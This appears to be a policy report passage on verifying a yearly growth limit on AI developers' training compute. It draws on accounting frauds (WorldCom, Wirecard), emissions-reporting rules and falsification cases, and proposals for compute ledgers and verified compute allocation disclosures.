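WorldCom, an American telecoms company, paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks. These "line costs" were its largest expense. Accounting rules required WorldCom to deduct them from profit immediately, whereas the cost of an asset, such as a cable, is spread over several years. Between January 2001 and March 2002, WorldCom understated its line costs by about $3.8 billion, mostly by recording $3.5 billion of them as assets. According to the complaint that the SEC filed on 26 June 2002, WorldCom reported line costs of $14.7 billion for 2001 when the true figure was about $17.8 billion, and a pre-tax profit of $2.4 billion when it had lost about $660 million.

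*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the findings of a special committee of WorldCom's board, traced the fraud back to 1999. It identified about $9.25 billion of improper entries: $0.9 billion in 1999, $3.9 billion in 2000, $3.6 billion in 2001 and $0.8 billion in early 2002. In the first two years, WorldCom mainly reduced its reported line costs by drawing down sums it had set aside for future bills. When those sums ran low, it turned to recording costs as assets.

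A test of existence would have caught the false assets, because an auditor who traced any of the entries back would have found no source document. The entries were huge and often round, such as one for exactly $560,000,000 in July 2001. Comparing two schedules could also have revealed a problem. For the first nine months of 2001, a schedule from WorldCom showed $5.6 billion leaving the account for unfinished construction, while the papers of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, showed $2.7 billion. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that Andersen looked into the $2.9 billion difference. They thought it may well have included some of the line costs but could not be certain.

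Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, repeatedly asked for access to the company's computerised general ledger. WorldCom refused, and Andersen apparently never told the board's audit committee. Andersen's tests of capital spending started from approved projects, and the false entries did not belong to any project. It also relied on software that looked for unusual changes, but the fraud was meant to prevent such changes. WorldCom reported line costs of about 42% of revenue quarter after quarter, although the true share was typically above 50%. An auditor checking a growth limit should be wary of a developer whose growth comes out just below the limit every year.

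WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the false assets within about three weeks of first hearing of them. A team member gained access to the journal system and quickly found the first entry. On 17 June 2002, the controller, David Myers, admitted to the auditors that he had no support for the entries. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had asked them to postpone their audit because he wanted to "clean up" some items first. He apparently planned to write off the inflated assets as part of a large restructuring. That would have removed them from the books with a plausible explanation, but left the false profits for 2001 in place.

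On 24 June 2002, Andersen withdrew its opinion on WorldCom's 2001 accounts. The next day, WorldCom announced that it would restate 2001 and the first quarter of 2002 by $3.85 billion. It asked its new auditor, KPMG, to audit both years in full (WorldCom, 2002). WorldCom later found another $3.83 billion of misreported earnings, going back to 1999. A regulator that recalculated a developer's allowances after a first restatement might therefore have to recalculate them after a second.

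### Wirecard: cash that did not exist

Wirecard was a German payments company whose auditor, EY, gave it unqualified opinions for almost a decade. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, on paper half its revenue and all its profit came from payments processed by partner companies in Asia. The proceeds were supposedly in trust accounts, where someone else holds money on a company's behalf.

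On 18 June 2020, Wirecard delayed its annual results because EY could not confirm the location of about €1.9 billion and there were signs of false balance confirmations (Thomson, *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing*, 2020). Two Philippine banks said to hold the money denied having any dealings with Wirecard, and one said a document carried forged signatures of its staff (MarketBeat, 2020). On 22 June, Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist (*Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company*, 2020).

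A bank confirmation, which tests whether an asset exists, should have caught this. The auditor writes to the bank, using contact details the auditor has found independently, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The two banks' denials suggest that neither would have given a confirmation. But a forged confirmation can make it look as though a bank has already replied. Wambach and Haendel (2021), auditors assisting the German parliament's inquiry, examined one confirmation that lacked the account numbers given in earlier ones. They thought that this and two other inconsistencies could cast doubt on it.

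The audit trail behind the cash was also incomplete. In an earlier inquiry, KPMG could not verify €1 billion of revenue from 2016 to 2018, according to The Trusted Professional. BTW Media reports that investigators could not obtain evidence including individual transaction records, complete contracts and old bank statements. Gaps that large would justify a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

In 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. The Independent reported that APAS fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients "of public interest", though EY could appeal. The first-audit tests in ISA 510 would not have helped in those years, because they apply only when the auditor is new. Under a growth limit, requiring developers to change auditors every few years would at least give a new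 auditor a reason to examine the old figures.

### How much of this would work for compute

Most of these procedures could also be applied to compute. A compute auditor could test the same four assertions, check that last year's closing total matches this year's opening figure, and decline to give an opinion when the evidence is missing. But financial auditors have two other advantages that a compute auditor would only partly share.

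One safeguard is double entry, in which a company records every transaction in two accounts. If it buys a server for $1,000, its cash falls by $1,000 and its equipment rises by $1,000. A company that invents a sale also has to invent the cash or customer debt that came from it. Wirecard's Asian revenue needed matching cash, which an auditor could check with a bank. Double entry didn't protect against the false entries at WorldCom, because each one reduced an expense and raised an asset by the same amount, so the books still balanced.

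In a compute ledger, the chip time a developer had must equal the time it used plus the time the chips sat idle. A developer that invented a training run would have to take the hours from idle time or from another workload, which limits how much it could overstate its training. But the developer supplies all of these figures, and a ledger that listed time spent serving customers as training would still balance, as WorldCom's books did.

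The other advantage is that outsiders keep their own records of a company's money. A bank knows how much cash a customer has and normally gains nothing by exaggerating it. Cloud providers and chip suppliers are the nearest equivalent for compute, but their records cover less. A cloud invoice can show how many chip-hours a developer rented, but not whether it used them to train models or to serve customers. A chip supplier knows how many chips it sold, but not how heavily they were used. If a developer runs its own data centres, the only outside evidence of daily use may be indirect, such as electricity bills. A cloud provider that has invested in the developer is also less independent than a bank. An auditor would need to get these records directly from the provider or supplier, since a copy from the developer could be forged, as Wirecard's bank documents were.

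## How emissions reporting keeps figures comparable across years

Many climate targets compare emissions with an earlier year, so they raise much the same problem as a growth limit. A company that promises to emit at most 60% of what it emitted in 2020 is using the growth-limit formula with g = 0.6, and it can make the promise easier to keep by overstating its 2020 emissions. The main difference is that a climate target usually keeps the same base year for a long time, while a yearly growth limit needs a new opening figure each time. Emissions, like compute and unlike profit, are also a physical quantity, so emissions reporting rules cover meters, conversion factors and measurement error as well as paperwork.

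### Measuring emissions in the EU carbon market

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories and airlines must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent in some other gases. Allowances cost money, so an operator saves money by underreporting its emissions. The European Commission set the measurement rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which it has since amended.

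Each operator must write a monitoring plan and have the national authority approve it. The plan lists every source of emissions, the location and accuracy of every meter, and the formulas for calculating emissions. The operator must then use the same methods and data sources every year unless the authority approves a change. The operator records what each change altered, why, and from what date. A similar plan for compute would stop a developer from waiting for the year's figures and then choosing the definition that made its growth look smallest.

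Most operators calculate emissions from the fuel they burn:

emissions = fuel burned × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel if it burns completely, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that does burn. For example, completely burning 1,000 terajoules of natural gas, at a standard factor of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule, releases 56,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An operator can calculate how much fuel it burned by adjusting its deliveries for opening and closing stocks, as the shop did with its goods. It can use a supplier's invoices if the supplier is independent.

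Alternatively, a meter in the chimney can continuously measure the concentration of the gas and the flow rate. An operator that measures carbon dioxide this way usually also has to calculate it from the fuel as a cross-check.

### Accuracy tiers and what they mean for growth

The regulation sets up to four tiers of accuracy for measuring fuel. Each tier limits the uncertainty, meaning the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year normally have to meet the highest tier for their main fuels, unless doing so is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

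Growth is a ratio of two measurements, so it is less certain than either of them. If the errors in the two years are unrelated, the uncertainty of the ratio is about √2 times that of a single year:

| Tier | Permitted uncertainty for most fuels | Uncertainty in growth between two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±10.6% |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7.1% |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±3.5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2.1% |

In the earlier example, a developer reported growth of 1.5 against a limit of 1.58, a margin of about 5%. Tier 3 measurements would be good enough to show that it had complied, but tier 2 measurements would not.

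An error that repeats every year distorts a growth rate much less than an error in only one year. If a meter always reads 3% high, both years' figures are 3% too high and the growth rate is still correct. An auditor of a growth limit should therefore care more about whether the developer measured both years in the same way than about whether either figure is exactly right. Replacing old chips with new ones can make the figures less comparable, because the conversion between chip generations may introduce an error into only one of the years.

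The 2018 version of the regulation has a formula for deciding when better measurement is worth its cost. The benefit is the reduction in uncertainty, multiplied by the yearly emissions from the fuel being measured and by €20 a tonne. For a plant emitting 400,000 tonnes a year, reducing the uncertainty from ±5% to ±2.5% is worth 0.025 × 400,000 × €20 = €200,000 a year. Under a growth limit, the value of accuracy would depend more on how close the developer was to the limit.

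### The yearly verifier

By 31 March, each operator submits a report on its emissions in the previous calendar year, which an independent verifier has already checked. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the rules for verifiers. A national body accredits each verifier for up to five years at a time and inspects it every year, partly by watching some of its staff at work.

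The verifier traces figures back to the source data, compares them with outside data and asks for an explanation of any unusual change from one year to the next. It must visit the site in its first year with an operator, after any significant change to the monitoring plan, and whenever it has not visited in the previous two years. A new verifier receives its predecessor's latest report. A firm may not verify a report if it helped write that report or design the operator's monitoring method.

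Verifiers aim for "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the report has no material errors. An error normally counts as material if it exceeds 5% of total emissions, or 2% at plants emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year. A 5% tolerance would be too loose for a growth limit. If a developer overstated last year's compute by 4% and understated this year's by 4%, both figures would pass, but a true growth factor of 1.71 would appear as 1.58.

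Operators have to keep the data they produce for at least ten years, three years longer than American financial auditors keep their papers.

### Estimates for missing data

When data are missing, the operator has to fill the gap with a conservative estimate. In the 2024 version of the monitoring regulation, the European Commission defines "conservative" as based on assumptions that ensure annual emissions are not underestimated, so losing records tends to cost the operator money. For example, if a chimney meter fails to record a gas concentration for an hour, the operator uses the average concentration plus twice the standard deviation. If the average is 200 milligrams per cubic metre and the standard deviation is 15, it enters 230. If an operator submits no verified report, the authority makes a conservative estimate of its emissions.

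Under a growth limit, an auditor would need two estimates of any compute missing from a developer's records, because this year's total is also the baseline for next year's allowance. Suppose a developer has records for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP but has lost those for one cluster, which could have used between 0.2 and 0.8 × 10^25. The auditor should assume the higher amount when checking this year's growth, for a total of 4.4 × 10^25, and the lower amount when setting next year's allowance, for a total of 3.8 × 10^25. If the limit were 1.58 times the previous year's total, using the higher total for both purposes would raise next year's allowance by 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, rewarding the developer for losing its records.

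EU law already guards against overstated figures where an operator would gain from them. The closest counterpart to an opening figure is the baseline data report, in which a factory states its past production and energy use to obtain free emission allowances. If the factory has no approved method for filling a gap in this report, the verifier must check that the factory's estimate is neither too low nor too high. The verifier must also visit the site for every baseline report, even if it could check the plant's annual report remotely.

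### Recalculating old years when the method changes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes guidance for countries on estimating their emissions. Its chapter on *Time series consistency* says countries should use the same method and data sources for every year as far as possible. Otherwise, the trend will reflect changes in the method as well as real changes in emissions. A country that adopts a better method should therefore recalculate earlier years with it.

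The GHG Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, gives the example of a country that began collecting data on animal feed and manure storage at large farms in 1999. The country used the data to revise its estimate for 2000 but not for earlier years, so its emissions appeared to rise between 1999 and 2000. The institute's training material for reviewers warns that such errors matter most in the base year and the latest year, because they determine the trend. A yearly growth limit would compare each year with the one before, so every year would serve once as the latest year and once as the base year.

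The data needed to apply the new method to old years often do not exist. One option is to apply both methods to a year that has the data for both, then scale the older figures by the ratio of the new result to the old. Suppose a developer counted only pre-training in 2025, for a total of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but from 2026 must also count later training stages. Its 2026 total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the old definition and 6 × 10^25 under the new one, a ratio of 1.2. Scaling the 2025 figure by 1.2 gives 4.2 × 10^25, so compute grew by a factor of 1.43 from 2025 to 2026.

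This assumes that the ratio was the same in both years. If the later stages added only 5% in 2025, the true figure was about 3.7 × 10^25 and growth was 1.63, which is over a limit of 1.58. Developers have been putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning, so scaling would probably overstate their earlier figures. It is therefore a poor substitute for a detailed breakdown of the earlier year.

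China's coal statistics show how much a restatement can change measured growth. In 2015, after a national economic census, China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its figures for past coal use. The figure for 2012 rose about 17%, from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes. The figure for 2000 changed much less, so measured growth between 2000 and 2012 rose from a factor of about 2.5 to about 3. If a limit had allowed coal use to grow by a factor of 2.8 over those years, China would have complied by the old figures but not by the new ones.

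Mixing old and new figures would have been worse, because it would have exaggerated growth. The revised figure for 2013, 4.24 billion tonnes, was 3% more than the revised figure for 2012 but 20% more than the original figure for 2012. A regulator that accepts a restatement would therefore have to switch every affected year to the new figures at the same time.

### When a company buys a plant

Changes to a company's structure and errors in its data can also stop past figures being comparable, and the GHG Protocol, a widely used standard for reporting company emissions, has rules for both. According to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2026), a company must choose a base year for which it has verifiable data, explain its choice, and have a written policy on when it will recalculate that year's emissions. Mergers, acquisitions, sales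 of parts of the business and the discovery of significant errors can all require a recalculation. Climate Leaders' *Tracking Emissions Over Time*, a guide from a former US government programme, describes the purpose as comparing "like with like" over time.

Suppose a company has 2024 as its base year and buys a plant at the start of 2026. All figures are in tonnes:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
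| The company's original plants | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |
| The plant it bought | 50,000 | 45,000 | −10% |
| Company total without recalculation | 100,000 | 155,000 | +55% |
| Company total with recalculation | 150,000 | 155,000 | +3% |

If the company does not recalculate its base year, its emissions appear to rise by more than half, although most of the increase comes from emissions that moved from one owner to another. To correct for this, the company adds 50,000 tonnes to its base-year emissions and the seller subtracts 50,000 tonnes from its own. If the company had built a new plant in 2025 instead, it would not recalculate, because the plant's emissions did not exist in the base year.

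The same method would work if one AI developer took over another. If the buyer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP last year and the company it bought used 2 × 10^25, the combined opening figure would be 6 × 10^25. But the rule should not extend to purchases of chips or data centres alone. Otherwise, a developer could increase its allowance by buying an old cluster and claiming the compute its previous owner had used for training on it. If the seller stayed in business, the regulator would also have to reduce the seller's opening figure, or both companies would get an allowance from the same past compute.

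A company doesn't have to recalculate its base-year emissions for every small change. The Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* notes that the GHG Protocol sets no numerical threshold, though California's former climate registry used a cumulative change of 10% of base-year emissions. Under that rule, three acquisitions that each changed the base-year figure by 4% would together trigger a recalculation. A 10% threshold would be too high for a growth limit if a 5% error could change whether a developer is found to comply. The GHG Protocol's requirement to recalculate for decreases as well as increases would be worth keeping, because a developer would otherwise have an incentive to report only the corrections that raised its opening figure and so lowered its measured growth.

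At a March 2026 meeting on revising the standard, a participant said that a full year's data for an acquired business is typically unavailable in the year of the purchase, according to minutes from the GHG Protocol (2026). The GHG Protocol plans guidance for cases where the acquired business has few or no records of its past emissions. The buyer of a small AI company could easily face the same problem, and under a growth limit it would gain from a high estimate of that company's past compute.

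### Falsified coal tests in China

China's national carbon market began trading in 2021, initially for power companies only. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment sent out 31 inspection teams from October to December that year, and on 14 March 2022 it named four firms in connection with false or badly checked emissions data, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*. Some of the firms prepared or verified reports for power companies. Not every charge applied to every firm, according to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data*, and S&P Global (2022) described the cases as ranging from incompetence to active falsification.

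The most serious accusations concerned Zhongtan Nengtou, which told clients to tamper with coal samples and made up results. The company admitted wrongdoing, according to Liu, in *China’s carbon market needs better data*. The ministry also found, China Daily reported, that SinoCarbon employees signed verification reports without having taken part in the work. It found that Qingdao Xinuo staff "walked around" and took photographs during site visits, and that the firm claimed to have checked coal-testing records that did not exist.

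One motive for the falsification came from a rule meant to encourage good data. A power company that did not test the carbon content of its coal had to use a deliberately high default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. If the actual value was 0.027, using the default would have raised the company's reported emissions by about 24%. S&P Global reported that this default triggered the falsification. Its report drew on SinoCarbon, which had an interest in blaming the rules, but a 24% increase is a clear incentive. A penalty for missing data gives companies a reason to supply the data, which a dishonest company can fabricate.

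Inspectors could expose most of this by comparing the verification report with evidence the work would have left, such as laboratory records, retained coal samples and the signatories' travel records. The EU's ban on verifying one's own consulting work would remove one conflict of interest. China also responded with tougher penalties. In August 2023, its highest court and prosecution service issued an interpretation of criminal law that covers false documents in pollution cases, which CGTN (2023) reported as part of an effort to make falsifying carbon data a crime.

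### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In the Volkswagen case, the test readings were accurate but did not represent how the cars normally ran. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned on the full pollution controls during a test and reduced them in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

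Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A more accurate laboratory meter would not have helped. Similarly, a compute inspector who measured a data centre only on dates agreed in advance could get correct readings that were weak evidence about the rest of the year. Continuous records, or checks at times the developer could not predict, would be better evidence.

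### What could replace fuel bills and chimney meters

Emissions auditors have physical evidence that does not depend on the operator's report. A supplier's invoice shows how much gas a power station bought, and the chemistry of combustion determines, within narrow limits, how much carbon dioxide that gas releases. A terajoule of natural gas releases about 56 tonnes in any boiler that burns it completely, so an auditor who finds 40 tonnes in the report knows there is a problem.

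For compute, the nearest equivalents are chip counts, cloud invoices and electricity bills. But the number of operations a terajoule of electricity can power depends on the chip model, the number format and how well the software keeps the chip supplied with work.

The coal cases suggest that a compute ledger would be weakest where it relies on the developer's own logs. A coal plant's emissions are the amount of coal burned multiplied by its carbon content, and the falsified tests were of carbon content, which a delivery invoice may not show. Similarly, training compute is the chip-hours spent on training multiplied by the average operations per chip-hour. Outside evidence constrains total chip-hours fairly well, but the share spent on training and the operations per chip-hour come mostly from the developer's logs. An auditor could test those logs by repeating short stretches of training from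 saved checkpoints, much as a laboratory might retest a stored sample of coal.

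## Setting up the compute ledger: scope, units and entries

An emissions report usually covers a single plant with a clear boundary, but an AI developer may spread its work over its own data centres, several cloud companies and a joint venture. The rules for a compute ledger therefore have to define first whose chips it covers, then which activities count, the unit, the period and who signs. The closest existing guidance comes from a handful of proposals for fixed thresholds and research caps, and some of it needs changing before an auditor can use it to compare one year with another.

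### Whose compute the ledger covers

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer broadly enough to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. Otherwise, two companies could split the work on a model and each stay under a threshold. A growth limit needs the broad definition too. If a company did its own reinforcement learning in 2026 and moved it to a subsidiary in 2027, a ledger for the parent alone would show a fall in compute that never happened.

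The ledger should also assign compute to the developer that uses the chips, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this for five leading developers, since some of them mostly rent. If the ledger counted only owned chips, it would be nearly empty for a developer that rents, and that developer's compute would appear to grow explosively in the year it opened its first data centre. The chip hours that Anthropic rents from Google therefore belong in Anthropic's ledger, not Google's, even though Google also develops AI.

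Public filings don't yet let outsiders check rented compute. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained on 3 November that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or disclosed how much it pays each of them. An auditor would need those contracts. The same three companies sell Claude to their own cloud customers, which brings in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue, so the rules would also have to say whose ledger includes the compute that serves those customers. That choice doesn't affect a limit on training compute, but under a limit on total compute, a developer could lower its figure by moving customers to a cloud marketplace whose compute didn't count.

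A developer can also pay another company for a model's answers and train on them. Casper and colleagues would count the compute behind those answers and accept an estimate, because the buyer often won't know the exact amount.

### Failed runs, experiments and synthetic data

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer spends on making a model, including work that the finished model did not strictly need. As an example of a narrow count, they cite the reported development cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 partly learned from. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches (versions trained and then abandoned).

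The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a narrower definition by outside experts. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the weights of deployed models, with specific exclusions. This suits the EU's threshold, which applies to one model at a time. Under a growth limit, leaving out abandoned models would let a developer that counted a disappointing run last year lower its reported growth by calling a similar run this year a failure.

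Experiments are hard to assign when compute is counted per model. If a developer tests a technique in March and uses it in three models by December, it is unclear which models' counts should include the test. Casper and colleagues accept that some such cases will stay ambiguous. A growth limit on the developer's total compute avoids the problem, because the test counts once, in the period when it ran.

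Experiments could be a sizeable entry in the ledger. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the requirements doubled each year. But Barnett also concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to have a dramatic effect on innovation, so counting experiments would make the ledger more complete without doing much to slow the discovery of better algorithms.

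Synthetic data and reinforcement learning make training hard to separate from inference. To make synthetic data, a model writes text that developers then use for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks before each change to its weights. On the chips, both kinds of work look much like answering customers' queries. A ledger that counted only the compute used to update weights as training would miss this work, so the ledger should also count any inference whose output goes into training.

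Internal use is a harder case because a coding agent that writes software for researchers speeds up development of the next model without training anything. A limit on training compute could reasonably leave out compute for internal use, but the ledger should still list it separately, since a developer may use much more of it from one year to the next.

### Seven principles for counting compute

Casper and colleagues wrote their recommendations for fixed thresholds and set them out as seven principles:

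1. Count all the cost and compute that goes into a project.
2. Leave out models and data that other people publish openly and the developer gets for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not make models more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
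6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

They suggest an exception to the second principle for anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months. Without this exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting its compute. The sixth principle covers projects that use a lot of money but little compute, or a lot of compute but little money. For example, text written by people costs a lot of money but uses almost no compute, whereas text written by a model uses a lot of compute but costs little.

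Two of the principles cause problems under a growth limit. The exemption for safety work gives a developer a reason to claim less of it in the base year and more afterwards. Regular updates, which Casper and colleagues think might come every three or six months, would make successive figures impossible to compare unless the developer recalculated the older ones. A regulator could introduce the changes once a year, along with an opening figure recalculated from the itemised report.

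### Operations needed and operations performed

There are two ways to count the operations in a training run, and they can give different answers. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both.

The parameter-based method works from the model's design. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

operations needed ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per weight. It then works out how each weight should change (the backward pass), which takes about four. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Some designs use only part of the model for each token, in which case N should include only the weights in use.

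The hardware-based method works from the chips:

operations performed = chips × seconds × maximum operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose 10,000 H100s train the same model for 46 days, or about 4 million seconds. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so together they could perform 4 × 10^25 in that time. At 40% utilisation, they perform 1.6 × 10^25.

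Both figures can be correct. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass once raises the work from six operations per weight to eight, which is the difference between 1.2 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP here. If developers repeat parts of it several times and the repeats add up to one and a half forward passes, the work rises to nine operations per weight, and a run that the developer reports as 10^25 FLOP has taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips.

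Switching from one count to the other between years would distort measured growth. Suppose training a developer's models needed 10^25 FLOP last year and 2 × 10^25 this year, a doubling. If the developer reports operations performed for last year (1.5 × 10^25) and operations needed for this year, its training compute appears to have grown by a factor of only 1.33.

Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero. That count is easier to compare with chip records, but it can fall when a developer buys chips with more memory and stops repeating work, even if its models keep growing at the same rate. The number of operations needed would probably be a better basis for a growth limit, with the number performed also recorded as a check.

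Erben and colleagues also use the two methods as a check, because a large gap between the two results may mean that the developer misreported something. For this comparison, they would ask the developer for the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. They would also compare the declared compute with data from cloud providers, if the law allowed it, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

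### Converting chips to H100-equivalent hours

Developers use several makes and generations of chip. To add them together, a ledger can convert every chip's time to hours of an Nvidia H100:

H100-equivalent hours = chip-hours × (chip's maximum speed ÷ H100's maximum speed).

With 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, the H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second and its predecessor, the A100, about 312 trillion. The ratio is 0.32, so a million hours on A100s count as 320,000 H100-equivalent hours.

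The ratio depends on the number format and on whether it reflects a chip's maximum speed or its speed on real training jobs. One engineer might rate a new chip at 2.5 H100s and another at 2.0, each with good reasons. Suppose a developer used 20 million H100 hours in both years, and its use of the new chip rose from 4 million hours to 12 million:

| Ratio for the new chip | Last year (million H100-equivalent hours) | This year | Growth |
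|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 in both years | 30 | 50 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 in both years | 28 | 44 | 1.57 |
| 2.5 last year, 2.0 this year | 30 | 44 | 1.47 |

This developer exceeds a limit of 1.58 with a ratio of 2.5 and stays within it with a ratio of 2.0, though it ran the same chips for the same hours. Changing the ratio between the two years makes growth look lower still. The regulator should therefore fix each chip's ratio when the chip comes into service, before any developer knows which value would favor it, and keep that ratio in later years. To correct a ratio that turned out to be badly wrong, the regulator would need the original hours for each type of chip as well as the converted total.

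A ledger needs to record both operations and H100-equivalent hours. Hours alone would miss a rise in utilisation from 30% to 45%, which would give a developer 1.5 times as much training out of the same hours. But hours are much easier than operations for an auditor to compare with the number of chips a developer had.

### The period and the signatures

A year is a sensible period for the limit because large training runs come in bursts. A developer that used 10^25 FLOP in one quarter and 4 × 10^25 in the next would break a quarterly growth limit of 1.58× even if its yearly total had not grown. Ledger entries should be more frequent than yearly and should record compute when it is used. If a 90-day run starts on 1 December, about a third of its compute belongs to the old year. If the ledger instead recorded each run on the day it finished, a developer could move a whole run's compute from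 one year to another by finishing slightly earlier or later.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish compute figures where misreporting is punished. Companies would first publish them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel with real liability. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully. They admit that executives could still lie, and that a company's leaders might not know about a conspiracy below them.

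It would help if different people signed for different facts in the ledger. Whoever runs the data centres knows the chip-hours, the head of research knows what each job was for, and the chief executive should answer for the total.

### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the record, and shows that the chip-hours left unverified are too few for a banned training run. That would be enough to check compliance with a fixed threshold, but it could leave too many chip-hours unverified to check compliance with a growth limit.

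In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a design for such records inside companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes regular reports on how a company uses its compute, which outside auditors verify. The auditors have to check that the compute they can see was used as the company reported, and that no other compute is hidden from them. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI, including waiting periods, needs these checks because a company could otherwise run a restricted model on hidden chips.

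Dean and Larsen's version starts with a log of every workload. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the type of work:

| Workload | User | What it ran | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| External inference (serving customers) | The customer's account or access key | Model and tokens | Transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
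| Internal inference | Access key | Model and tokens | Transcript, whether the output feeds into training, and links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model and tokens | Transcript, and a link to the workload it was monitoring |

The log omits transcripts from customers whose agreements forbid anyone to keep their data, so an auditor could count those tokens but not read them. Research entries also have no field for the model, so a lineage record would have to add the checkpoint each job started from.

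Next, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the workloads into capabilities work and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates idle time, which comes from spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that are not yet in use.

It then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not classify as capabilities work. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

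Dean and Larsen's example of a finished disclosure has this split:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output feeding back into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The design is only a few weeks old, and Dean and Larsen published it quickly. They consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown by itself and propose extra checks that they think could reduce the error to about 6%.

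### Why a share of compute is not enough

These disclosures report shares, so they have the same weakness as any share cap, which is that the amount of compute grows with the fleet. If Anthropic's spending grows as fast as Josh You estimates, a constant 64% share for capabilities research could mean that the compute used for it grows about fourfold each year.

Even a large cut in the share of compute used for capabilities work may not reduce the amount used. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show a developer reducing capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, with both figures including customer traffic that feeds into training. If the fleet grows from 100 units to 400 in the meantime, capabilities work rises from 66 units to 80. Under their suggested 15% cap, it would fall to 60 units that year, then rise to 240 the next if the fleet quadrupled again. They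 estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

The underlying log could still support a growth limit, because its entries are in chip-hours. An auditor would need the totals behind the percentages for both years.

Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. In September 2026, it estimated that between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research and development took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). These are shares of research compute, whereas Dean and Larsen's percentages are shares of all compute. Their example has 4 units of other research and 64 of capabilities research, so other research is also about 6% of research compute (4 ÷ 68).

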